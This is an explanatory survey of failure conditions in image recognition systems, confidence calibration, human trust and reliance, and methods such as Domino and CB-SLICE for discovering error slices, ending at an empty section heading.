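# Failure diagnosis and calibrated trust in deployed image recognition systems

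## How image recognition systems fail and what calibrated trust means

An image recognition system takes in a photograph, scan or video frame and labels what it shows. Hospitals use such systems to read X-rays, police forces to match faces, schools to watch for guns, and car makers to follow the road. Their errors cluster under particular circumstances, called failure conditions, such as blur, glare or an unfamiliar scanner. Developers who can describe a system's failure conditions have a chance of fixing the errors. Users who know the conditions can follow the system most of the time and overrule it when one of them applies.

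### From pixels to a decision

An image reaches the system as a grid of numbers, which give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings developers adjust on labelled example images, turns the grid into one raw number for each class it can recognise. This raw number is the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

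$$s_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

If a network that sorts pets produces a logit of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the scores are 0.88 and 0.12. The system answers "cat" with a confidence score of 0.88.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. In a 2025 online experiment, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had people supervise a cat-and-dog classifier (*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*). Pictures got a green border if the classifier's confidence was at least 80% and a yellow border otherwise. Similarly, a gun detector sends an alert when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives (alerts with no gun) but more false negatives (guns with no alert). No threshold removes both, so whoever sets it is deciding which error is worse.

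Because softmax scores must add up to 1, a plain classifier cannot output "neither". The pet classifier labels a squirrel as a cat or a dog, and with two classes the higher score is always at least 0.5. In practice it is often much higher. Harris and colleagues trace this to a closed-world assumption, meaning that developers build the classifier as if its training data contained every class that will appear in use.

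Before computing the logits, the network represents the image as an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Vision-language models extend the idea to text. The best-known early example is CLIP, which was trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs together and pushes those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairings apart. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example that, after training, the words "a photo of a cat" and a picture of a cat have nearly the same embedding. To classify an image, the user writes down the class names, and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's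 embedding. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP matched ResNet-50, a well-known older network, without using any of the 1.28 million training images.

Choosing classes by name introduces its own errors. *From What to How* (2025) catalogues more than 220 CLIP failures, some of which come from words with two meanings, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine). Newer vision-language models write free text instead of picking from a list. Their confidence score can be a rating that the model writes when asked, which is a different kind of number from a softmax score.

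### Where the errors come from

Degraded images are the most familiar source of failure. Phone photographs taken in poor light contain electronic noise, out-of-focus lenses blur images, and JPEG compression discards detail. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tests vision-language models on these three distortions because ordinary cameras and files routinely produce them. Accuracy falls as the distortion grows, but not always where a person would expect. In the benchmark *LAION-C* (2025), some recent models beat human viewers on pictures partly covered by stickers, probably by using the background that remains visible. Users therefore cannot assume that an image that is hard for people is hard for the system, or vice versa.

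Image recognition systems can fail on subgroups that are rare in their training data, and a shortage of test data can also hide the failure. A skin-cancer classifier trained mostly on photographs of pale skin has few examples from which to learn what a melanoma looks like on dark skin. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) wanted to check the winner of a large melanoma-detection contest across skin tones, using 603 images from a New York cancer centre. Dermatologists grade skin tone on a six-step scale, but the images included so few patients from the darker half that the comparison covered only the two lightest steps. The audit therefore produced no error rate for patients with darker skin, who are most at risk of a bad reading.

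Distribution shift occurs when a system receives images that differ from those it was trained on. A new mammography scanner can cause it even if the hospital's patients stay the same. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) collects real cases involving new scanners, different staining of tissue slides, wildlife cameras in new places, and different patient populations. The shifted images need not look damaged or be of lower quality, even when a slide has another laboratory's stain.

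A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the system is meant to recognise. Most photographs of polar bears contain snow, so a network can score well by recognising snow and then miss a polar bear on grass, an example given in *SwordBench* (2026). *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) measures this effect in CLIP on a test set that places birds against water or land. CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land, and land birds 99.1% of the time on land and 90.5% on water. Because only the background differs, this is good evidence of a shortcut. Natural photographs are harder to interpret. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds that CLIP's accuracy on animals in unusual places remains lower even with a grey background, so the background cannot be the only cause.

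Unlike the other causes of failure, wrong labels are the fault of the people who described the image. One ImageNet photograph is labeled only "sunglasses" although it also shows a T-shirt and a bubble, which are ImageNet classes too, so a system that answers "T-shirt" is marked wrong. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 of the test images. About 38% deserved several labels and 4.3% fitted no ImageNet class. Adding up the paper's categories gives roughly 14% of images for which the original label was not valid. With corrected labels, the measured accuracy of vision-language models that write text rose by up to 10.8 percentage points, while that of the best classifier trained on ImageNet itself did not change. That classifier was comfortably more accurate than GPT-4o overall, but on images with a single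 correct label that differed from the original one, it was right only 27% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. The classifier had plausibly learned the original annotators' habits along with the objects. Wrong labels can thus lead a system to learn errors in training, and in testing they can hide real errors or cause correct answers to be counted as errors.

### Calibration, and what an average conceals

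If a system's scores fell whenever its errors became likelier, the user could simply read the score. Whether scores can bear that use is a question of calibration. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, a system is calibrated if, of 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence score:

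$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

The usual measure of the departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts $n$ outputs by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, for instance from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. In each bin the tester compares the share of correct outputs, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

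$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 outputs into two bins. The 700 in the first bin have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 91% of the time, while the 300 in the second average 0.60 and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is $0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.058$. The first bin is overconfident and the second underconfident, but the two gaps don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. The ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins, and Roschewitz and colleagues add that it is unreliable on small test sets. They report it with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the scores and the actual outcomes and needs no bins.

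In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the day were more accurate than their small predecessors but overconfident, with confidence scores well above their accuracy. This is no longer the pattern on ordinary photographs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older network with an accuracy of 81.8% had an ECE of 0.038. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out images. This makes the scores more or less extreme without changing the answer. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

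Temperature scaling works for images like those used to set the temperature. Distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, and on heavily distorted images temperature scaling left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was without the correction. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better-calibrated confidence scores either. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026), a method that adapts CLIP to each new image raised its average accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet from 57% to 63%, but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.28. Written confidence ratings also seem unreliable. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) asked three low- and mid-priced commercial models to diagnose phone photographs of skin and rate their own confidence from one to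 five. The ratings were too high and barely tracked how difficult a case was. The study had only 78 cases, so it gives reason for caution about such ratings but not a precise measure of their reliability.

A system can have an ECE of zero and still report the wrong confidence for some kinds of images. Suppose a system is right on 99% of ordinary images, which make up 90% of what it sees, and on 59% of night images, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 95\%$. If it assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every output, all outputs fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence is 36 points too high for night images and 4 points too low for ordinary ones. The absolute value in the formula stops errors from cancelling between bins, but not within a bin. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because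 every image clears it or none does.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the missing quantity the grouping loss. Their own illustration is a cancer-risk score of 0.6 that is correct on average over a set of patients, although one subgroup consists entirely of people with cancer and in another only 20% have it. They split the expected error of a score into three parts:

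$$\text{total} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

The irreducible part of the loss comes from chance, which no system could remove. For squared error, the grouping loss is the average squared difference between each image's true probability and the average true probability of all images with the same score. Splitting the imaginary system's images into day and night shows that its grouping loss is at least $0.9 \times 0.04^2 + 0.1 \times 0.36^2 = 0.0144$, although its calibration loss is zero.

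Temperature scaling and similar methods cannot correct grouping loss, because images that had the same score before rescaling still share a score afterwards. Perez-Lebel and colleagues observed this problem when they tested 15 networks on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of ImageNet classes. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was calibrated on the whole set but strongly overconfident on one part of it and underconfident on another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests that it grows with distribution shift.

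A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a given collection as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that a system can meet this standard efficiently if the groups are large. That condition limits its usefulness, because scores are most in doubt for rare subgroups. Someone also has to specify the groups or find them through error slice discovery, the search for recognisable sets of images with unusually many errors.

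### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

So far, calibration has described scores, but the word also applies to people. *Trust in automation*, published in 2004 by the engineers Lee and See, is the starting point for most later work. It draws together research on autopilots, factory controls and human relationships. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its output. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. A radiologist under orders to follow the software relies on it whether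 or not she trusts it.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Someone can therefore let a classifier sort holiday pictures but not biopsies, even though their opinion of it is the same in both cases, because the perceived risk differs.

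Experimenters need to distinguish attitudes from behavior because questionnaires record only attitudes, and the two can differ. In the study by Harris and colleagues, 130 participants checked five rounds of 15 pictures. Each round contained five errors, all marked by a yellow border. Half the participants saw errors that confused cats and dogs, while the other half saw errors involving squirrels and other animals the classifier had not been trained on. The squirrel group reported understanding the classifier more clearly, but they were no more willing to rely on it and corrected fewer of its errors. Trust need not explain the difference in performance, since the groups had different corrections to make. Still, a designer who looked only at the ratings for understanding would have chosen the version in which participants corrected fewer errors.

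Overreliance is following the system when the user is more likely to be right, and underreliance is overruling the system when it is more likely to be right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Experimenters have measured this bias by giving radiologists wrong suggestions. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on the odds at the time of the decision, so a user who follows a system that is right 99% of the time has not overrelied if it turns out to be wrong.

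Lee and See argue that for trust to produce appropriate reliance, it must match the system's capability, which is calibration in the second sense. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Trust also needs resolution, meaning that large differences in capability lead to large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions of the system and changes with the situation. If a user trusts the imaginary system exactly as much as its 95% accuracy deserves, day and night, that trust is calibrated on average but lacks specificity, like the constant score of 0.95.

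### What knowing one failure condition is worth

Suppose the imaginary system has a user who, working alone, is right on 80% of ordinary images and 80% of night images. The user is much less accurate than the system overall but more accurate at night, when the system is right on 59% of images.

| Strategy | Ordinary images (90%) | Night images (10%) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| User works alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
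| User always follows the system | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| User overrules it only at night | 99% | 80% | 97.1% |

The last figure is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.971$. Over 10,000 images, errors fall from 500 to 290, although neither the system nor the user has become more accurate. Knowing when to interfere depends on comparing the user's accuracy with the system's within each condition. A user who compared only the overall figures of 80% and 95% would conclude that they should never interfere.

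The gain depends on night images staying at 10% of the total, the accuracy figures holding in use, and all errors being equally serious. The last assumption is false for a car, which may either brake for nothing or fail to brake for a pedestrian. The user must also still reach 80% accuracy at night when they can see the system's answer. Automation bias makes this harder. Each time the user accepts a wrong answer on an image they would have got right without the system, the 21-point advantage shrinks.

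Above all, the user must be able to tell which images are which. Let $h$ be the share of night images that the user correctly picks out and overrules, and $f$ the share of ordinary images that the user overrules by mistake. If accuracy within each kind of image does not depend on which ones the user picks, the combined accuracy is

$$0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.21 \times h - 0.9 \times 0.19 \times f = 0.95 + 0.021h - 0.171f$$

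With $h = 1$ and $f = 0$ this gives the 97.1%. Needless overruling does a lot of harm because ordinary images are so common. A user who catches every night image but also overrules more than about 12% of the ordinary ones would do better by always following the system. A user who overrules a tenth of all images at random gets 93.5%.

Knowing the conditions in which a system often fails is less precise than knowing which images it gets wrong. At night the system is still right more often than not, so a user who always overrules it then discards those correct answers. If the user and system erred independently, and the user knew exactly which images the system had wrong, the pair would reach 99%. Failure detectors, which estimate whether the system is likely to be wrong on the current image, aim to capture part of that remaining gain. Anyone can see that it is dark, but users can't see a new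 scanner's slightly different contrast or a shortcut the system relies on, so $h$ stays near zero for such failures until someone finds the condition and tells the user.

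## Finding the groups of images on which a classifier fails

*Towards Transparent Systems* (Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, 2014) proposes that vision systems come with a specification sheet, a short plain-language list of the conditions under which the system is likely to fail. The paper's example sheet for a celebrity-recognition system lists blurry photographs, faces turned away from the camera, and young white women with heavy make-up. The paper suggests that researchers could collect more training images for the groups on the sheet. A self-driving car could skip video frames that match an entry and decide slightly later on better evidence. A user could take a better-lit photograph or disregard the answer, and a buyer who mostly watches Indian films could avoid an app that fails on Indian faces.

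To write a sheet automatically, the method needs labelled images, some of which the classifier gets wrong, and a list of attributes that people have marked as present or absent, such as "blond hair" or "lives in forest". A standard clustering procedure first sorts the misclassified images into $K$ groups by their attributes. For each group $k$, a logistic regression then learns weights $w_k$ that separate the group's images from correctly classified ones. It chooses the weights that maximise

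$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_k) - \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{M} |w_{k,m}|$$

where $x_i$ lists the $M$ attributes of image $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for an image in the group and 0 for a correctly classified one. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The few attributes that keep a weight become the entry on the sheet, for instance "not male, blond hair, pointy nose, high cheekbones". Each misclassified image then moves to the group whose regression gives it the highest score, and the regressions run again until the groups stop changing, which took fewer than four rounds on average.

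Bansal and colleagues tried this on photographs of 60 celebrities and 37 animal species, with classifiers that were right only 55% and 40% of the time, respectively. They measured how well a reader of the sheet who never misjudged an attribute could predict errors. Averaged over strict and lax versions of the sheet, 55% of the face images that such a reader flagged were real errors, compared with 45% of images flagged at random. For animals, the figures were 71% and 61%. An automatic version, which combined 21 sheets with the classifier's confidence, reached 68% for faces and 77% for animals, compared with 64% and 77% for confidence alone.

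The sheet therefore added little to the confidence score as a predictor. Its advantage is that people can read it. Untrained online workers who saw only an entry's attributes correctly judged whether an image fitted that entry 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, against 50% for guessing. But an average sheet had about ten entries with four to seven attributes each, which is a lot to check for every photograph. The sheet also could not include conditions missing from the hand-made list of 73 attributes for faces or 85 for animals.

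### Replacing the hand-made attributes

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) reduced the dependence on hand-made lists with a set of tools called Pandora. The paper applied Pandora to a photo-captioning system in which one component detects words that fit the image, another turns them into sentences, and a third picks the best sentence. Pandora sorts the photographs by topic and then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether people will find a caption satisfactory. The questions can be about objects that people listed or words that the system's detector produced.

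People accepted 58% of 1,000 captions, but among the topics that Nushi and colleagues list, acceptance ranged from 46% for pictures of men with phones, ties or hats to 100% for vegetables. A single decision tree for all topics, using the objects that people listed, predicted acceptance correctly 60% of the time, barely better than always guessing "yes". Separate trees for each topic reached 76%. Trees built on the detector's words did at least as well, so hand labelling was not essential. They also revealed faults that nobody would have thought to list. In the baseball group, the caption was usually wrong when the detector reported a kite, so a developer would know to check the detector before the component that writes sentences.

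*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) presents Barlow, a tool whose attributes are the internal features of a second network rather than words. This second network is trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, and the features of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested classifier was wrong, and fits a decision tree at most three questions deep. To find out what a feature stands for, the developer looks at the images in which it is strongest, heat maps that show where it responds, and copies of the images altered to amplify it.

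On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of purses. When a feature that seemed to represent the buckle was weak, the error rate was 42%, and these images accounted for 64% of all errors on purses. This pattern is a clue to the cause but doesn't establish it, because purses without a visible buckle may be harder to recognise for other reasons. The features can also take some effort to interpret. Singla and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft two classes each to diagnose. All of them could describe the features for at least one class, but four had trouble with the other, in some cases because a single feature responded to two things, such as sky and wires.

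### Domino: clustering errors and naming the clusters

Domino, developed at Stanford (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), also automates the naming of these groups. It works on labelled images not used in training and needs nothing from the classifier except its answers, so it can test a commercial system whose inner workings are secret.

The first step is to turn each image into an embedding, for photographs with CLIP. For chest X-rays, which CLIP represents poorly, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports. Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a centre and a spread in the space of embeddings, a typical mix of true labels, and a typical mix of predictions. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

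$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of images in cluster $j$, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the embedding, true label and predicted label of image $i$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Without the labels and predictions, the method would group images by appearance alone, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.

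Suppose a detector reports a bird in an empty sky, so the label is "no bird" and the prediction is "bird". In cluster A, which consists mostly of such false positives, 90% of the labels are "no bird" and 90% of the predictions are "bird". In cluster B, 90% of both are "no bird". With a weight of $\gamma = 1$, this label and prediction are nine times as likely in cluster A as in cluster B ($0.9 \times 0.9$ against $0.9 \times 0.1$). With $\gamma = 10$, the value in the experiments, the ratio becomes $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The embedding can still offset this ratio. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, each of which contributes its own factor to the likelihood, so an average factor of 1.19 in favour of cluster B would be enough. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower the weight if the images in a cluster seem to have nothing in common, and to raise it if the clusters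 contain too few errors.

The weight favors clusters whose images share a label and share a prediction, even if every prediction is correct. Domino therefore fits 25 clusters and returns only those whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of labels. This measure would miss a cluster made up equally of false positives and false negatives, because the two mixes match even though every prediction is wrong. To make such clusters unlikely, Domino starts each one from images that mostly share the same label and prediction.

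To name a cluster, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The difference represents what distinguishes these images from others of their class. Domino compares it with the text embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

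Since nobody knows all the groups on which a real classifier fails, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures and checked whether Domino found them. They made a known group rare in the training data, tied the label to an irrelevant feature, or mislabelled part of a group. They kept a case only if the resulting network was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on that group. This left 1,235 cases, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of them, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% of the cases with a rare group, 41% of those with a label tied to an irrelevant feature and 39% of those with wrong labels.

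Domino missed the planted slice in nearly two-thirds of the cases. In some of these it may have found a real failure instead, since a trained network also fails on groups that nobody planted. But it did worst on rare groups, which ordinary testing is also most likely to miss. For shortcuts, a table of true against predicted labels sometimes identified the slice more reliably than the mixture model did. If Domino finds no failing group, that is only weak evidence that the classifier has none.

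### What newer methods add

Most papers on later methods report Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. The score is computed by pairing each planted slice with the discovered slice that matches it best. Developers cannot choose the best match this way because they do not know the true slices in advance, so the scores somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice.

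One weakness of Domino is that its descriptions come from CLIP and so aren't based on how the tested classifier reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then compute the class from those scores alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that would change the class most if switched on or off, and clusters the misclassified images by their scores on these concepts. It names each cluster after the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

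Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino and four other methods on four datasets, each with two known error slices. The table gives the results for Domino and CB-SLICE on networks that learned concepts and classes together. "Purity" is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known slice.

| Dataset | Known error slices | Domino: Precision@10 / purity | CB-SLICE: Precision@10 / purity |
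|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land, land birds on water | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (pets) | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | Pairs of ones not coloured red, pairs of twos | 0.41 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

The gain in purity is large, partly because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while Domino's clusters also contain correct answers. CB-SLICE also benefited from a list of concepts that included the attributes defining the known slices, such as the background behind a bird or the colour red. On a new problem, somebody would have to think of those concepts first, as with the specification sheet.

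With good concepts, a diagnosis can reveal a different cause of errors than the one assumed. Waterbirds is a standard test of whether a classifier relies on the background, yet the network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE found a slice of the remaining errors in which the network had wrongly scored the birds as medium-sized, a trait found mostly in waterbirds in this dataset. Adding more photographs of land birds on water would not target that error precisely.

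Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, keep Domino's mixture model but add other data to the image embeddings. Hospitals store X-rays with a written report and metadata, such as the angle of view, and the embeddings can include either or both. They planted three failures in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and repeated each experiment 100 times with 300 test images. They compared the combined embeddings with image-only embeddings and with a baseline that measured, without clustering, how many of all the misclassified images had the planted attribute.

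For a classifier of enlarged hearts that had seen few side views, Precision@10 was 0.62 with images alone, 0.74 with images, reports and metadata together, and 0.91 with metadata alone. The 0.91 is less impressive because the metadata record the angle of view, which was the planted attribute. For a collapsed-lung classifier that had learned to rely on tubes and other devices, adding metadata to the images raised the score from 0.57 to 0.64. Wrong labels were the hardest case, with images alone scoring 0.67, no better than the baseline, and images, reports and metadata together scoring only 0.51. The clusters were unstable with only 60 images from the failing group in each test set, and the scores improved with 90.

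The framework also lists words that are unusually common in the reports and metadata of failing images. In the experiment with wrong labels, the most distinctive word was "portable". The planted group was frontal X-rays, and portable machines take frontal views, so the word was a good clue, though obscure to anyone but a radiologist.

Object detectors, which find and outline every object in an image, require a search over individual objects rather than whole images. In a street photograph, a detector may find nine bicycles and miss a tenth behind a pedestrian, and a label for the whole image would not show how the tenth differed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses Domino's order by writing the descriptions first. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", some from general knowledge and some from captions of the images. A vision-language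 model then scores how well each object fits each condition from 0 to 1, and a statistical test selects the conditions for which errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

Zhang and colleagues at Apple also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three senior researchers defined 21 error slices for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar set for segmentation, the task of tracing an object's exact outline. GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73 on detection, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a recent method that searches combinations of short tags. On the top five images the two were nearly equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, when HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD. Full sentences probably do better because tags cannot easily express that one object blocks another, or that a dumpster looks like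 a truck.

### Whether slices lead developers to the right conclusion

These scores all compare one set of images with another, but a developer needs a true statement about the classifier. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can get one from slices. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and did not deliberately introduce any failures. Fifteen computer science students then looked at 60 groups of 20 images between them. Each group came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or a random sample of misclassified images. Three students saw each group and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses.

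Johnson and colleagues checked the hypotheses on new images. For example, if a student wrote that the network missed broccoli on pizza, they searched for up to 40 pictures of broccoli on pizza and measured the network's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points worse on these pictures than on broccoli in general. They found enough pictures to test 136 hypotheses. Among these, 73% of the hypotheses based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. The only statistically significant difference was between Domino and the random errors. This difference may be partly due to the search for new pictures, which used CLIP, as Domino does.

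Slice discovery can therefore help, but about a quarter of the students' hypotheses were false with the better tool, and half with the other. The students could not tell which hypotheses were false. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fitted the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two tools. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices, and for 30% they gave three different descriptions.

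A slice can look convincing and still be false because the tools select for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of stop signs, with or without snow. It misses 100 of the signs in 1,000 snowy photographs, and a tool that gathers similar-looking errors can fill a slice with 20 of them. The developer sees 20 missed stop signs in snow and concludes that snow is the problem, because the tool doesn't show the 900 snowy photographs in which the detector worked. Several students asked for a way to see how the network did on other images that fitted their description.

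Letting a model write the description doesn't solve the problem. Konforti and colleagues used Domino's naming step on a slice of misclassified women, and it returned "man" as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of GH-ESD's 102 conditions was related to a slice defined by experts. It judged that 74% were, and these covered 90% of the experts' slices. For HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags, the corresponding figures were 36% and 71%. This is good evidence that sentences describe failures better than tags do, but being related to an expert's slice is a looser standard than a measured drop in accuracy on new images.

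Testing more candidate groups also produces more false slices, even if the classifier has no systematic weakness. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of images, it has about a 4.3% chance of making at least five errors on a group of 20 images that are no harder than the rest, for an apparent error rate of 25% or more. On average, about four of 102 such groups would look bad by chance, and about 158 of 3,666.

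Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence when they test more hypotheses. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester computes a p-value for each of $m$ candidates, the probability of a pattern at least as strong if the condition had no effect. The tester then sorts the values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and accepts the first $k$ candidates. Under fairly mild assumptions, the expected share of false discoveries among them is then at most $q$. If only one of 3,666 candidates is real and $q$ is 0.05, its p-value must be below about 0.000014.

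GH-ESD's standard test sorts the objects by how well they fit a condition, slides a window along them, and keeps the condition if the error rate rises steeply enough in at least one window. The test does not use p-values, and a condition can pass by chance because a window can contain as few as five objects and only the steepest window counts. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with rank correlations and p-values, which performed about as well and held up under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Their benchmark is easier than real use for both versions, because they replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors that generate false slices in practice.

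The safest check is to write the condition down, collect new images that fit it, and measure the accuracy again, as Johnson and colleagues did. The images need to be new because those that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it.

### Errors that are missing from the test data

Slice discovery can find only failures that occur in the images a developer already has. If a test set contains no photographs taken through a dirty lens, clustering its images cannot reveal whether the classifier fails on such photographs. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) proposes collecting failure reports from users, which are short descriptions of how or why the system went wrong on a particular image.

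Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary airport that photographs travellers without their glasses. A network checks each picture for glasses, and a kiosk invites travellers to write a sentence when the check is wrong. For their study, they trained such a network on celebrity portraits. It was more than 99% accurate, so a conventional test would have raised little concern. They then collected reports on its errors from online workers.

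Failure reports resemble software bug reports, but one bug report can be enough to locate a faulty line of code, whereas diagnosing a neural network takes many reports of the same problem. A single wrong answer may be an accident, and there is no log showing its cause. Cabrera and colleagues built Deblinder, a tool that places similar reports close together on a map. A developer who notices a pattern can search for similar images, or alter an image to see whether the answer changes. In a study, ten practitioners used Deblinder to find consistent failures, and a network retrained on extra data for those failures performed better.

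Relying on user reports works only if users can understand the image and see the system's answer. A traveller can tell when a system is wrong about whether he is wearing glasses, but a patient cannot tell that software has overlooked a tumour. People report the errors they notice, and the person affected by a missed detection often doesn't notice it. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the error rate, since it depends on how many people use the system under each condition and how much an error annoys them. Hypotheses drawn from reports need the same check on new images as a slice does.

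### Repairing a slice without breaking another

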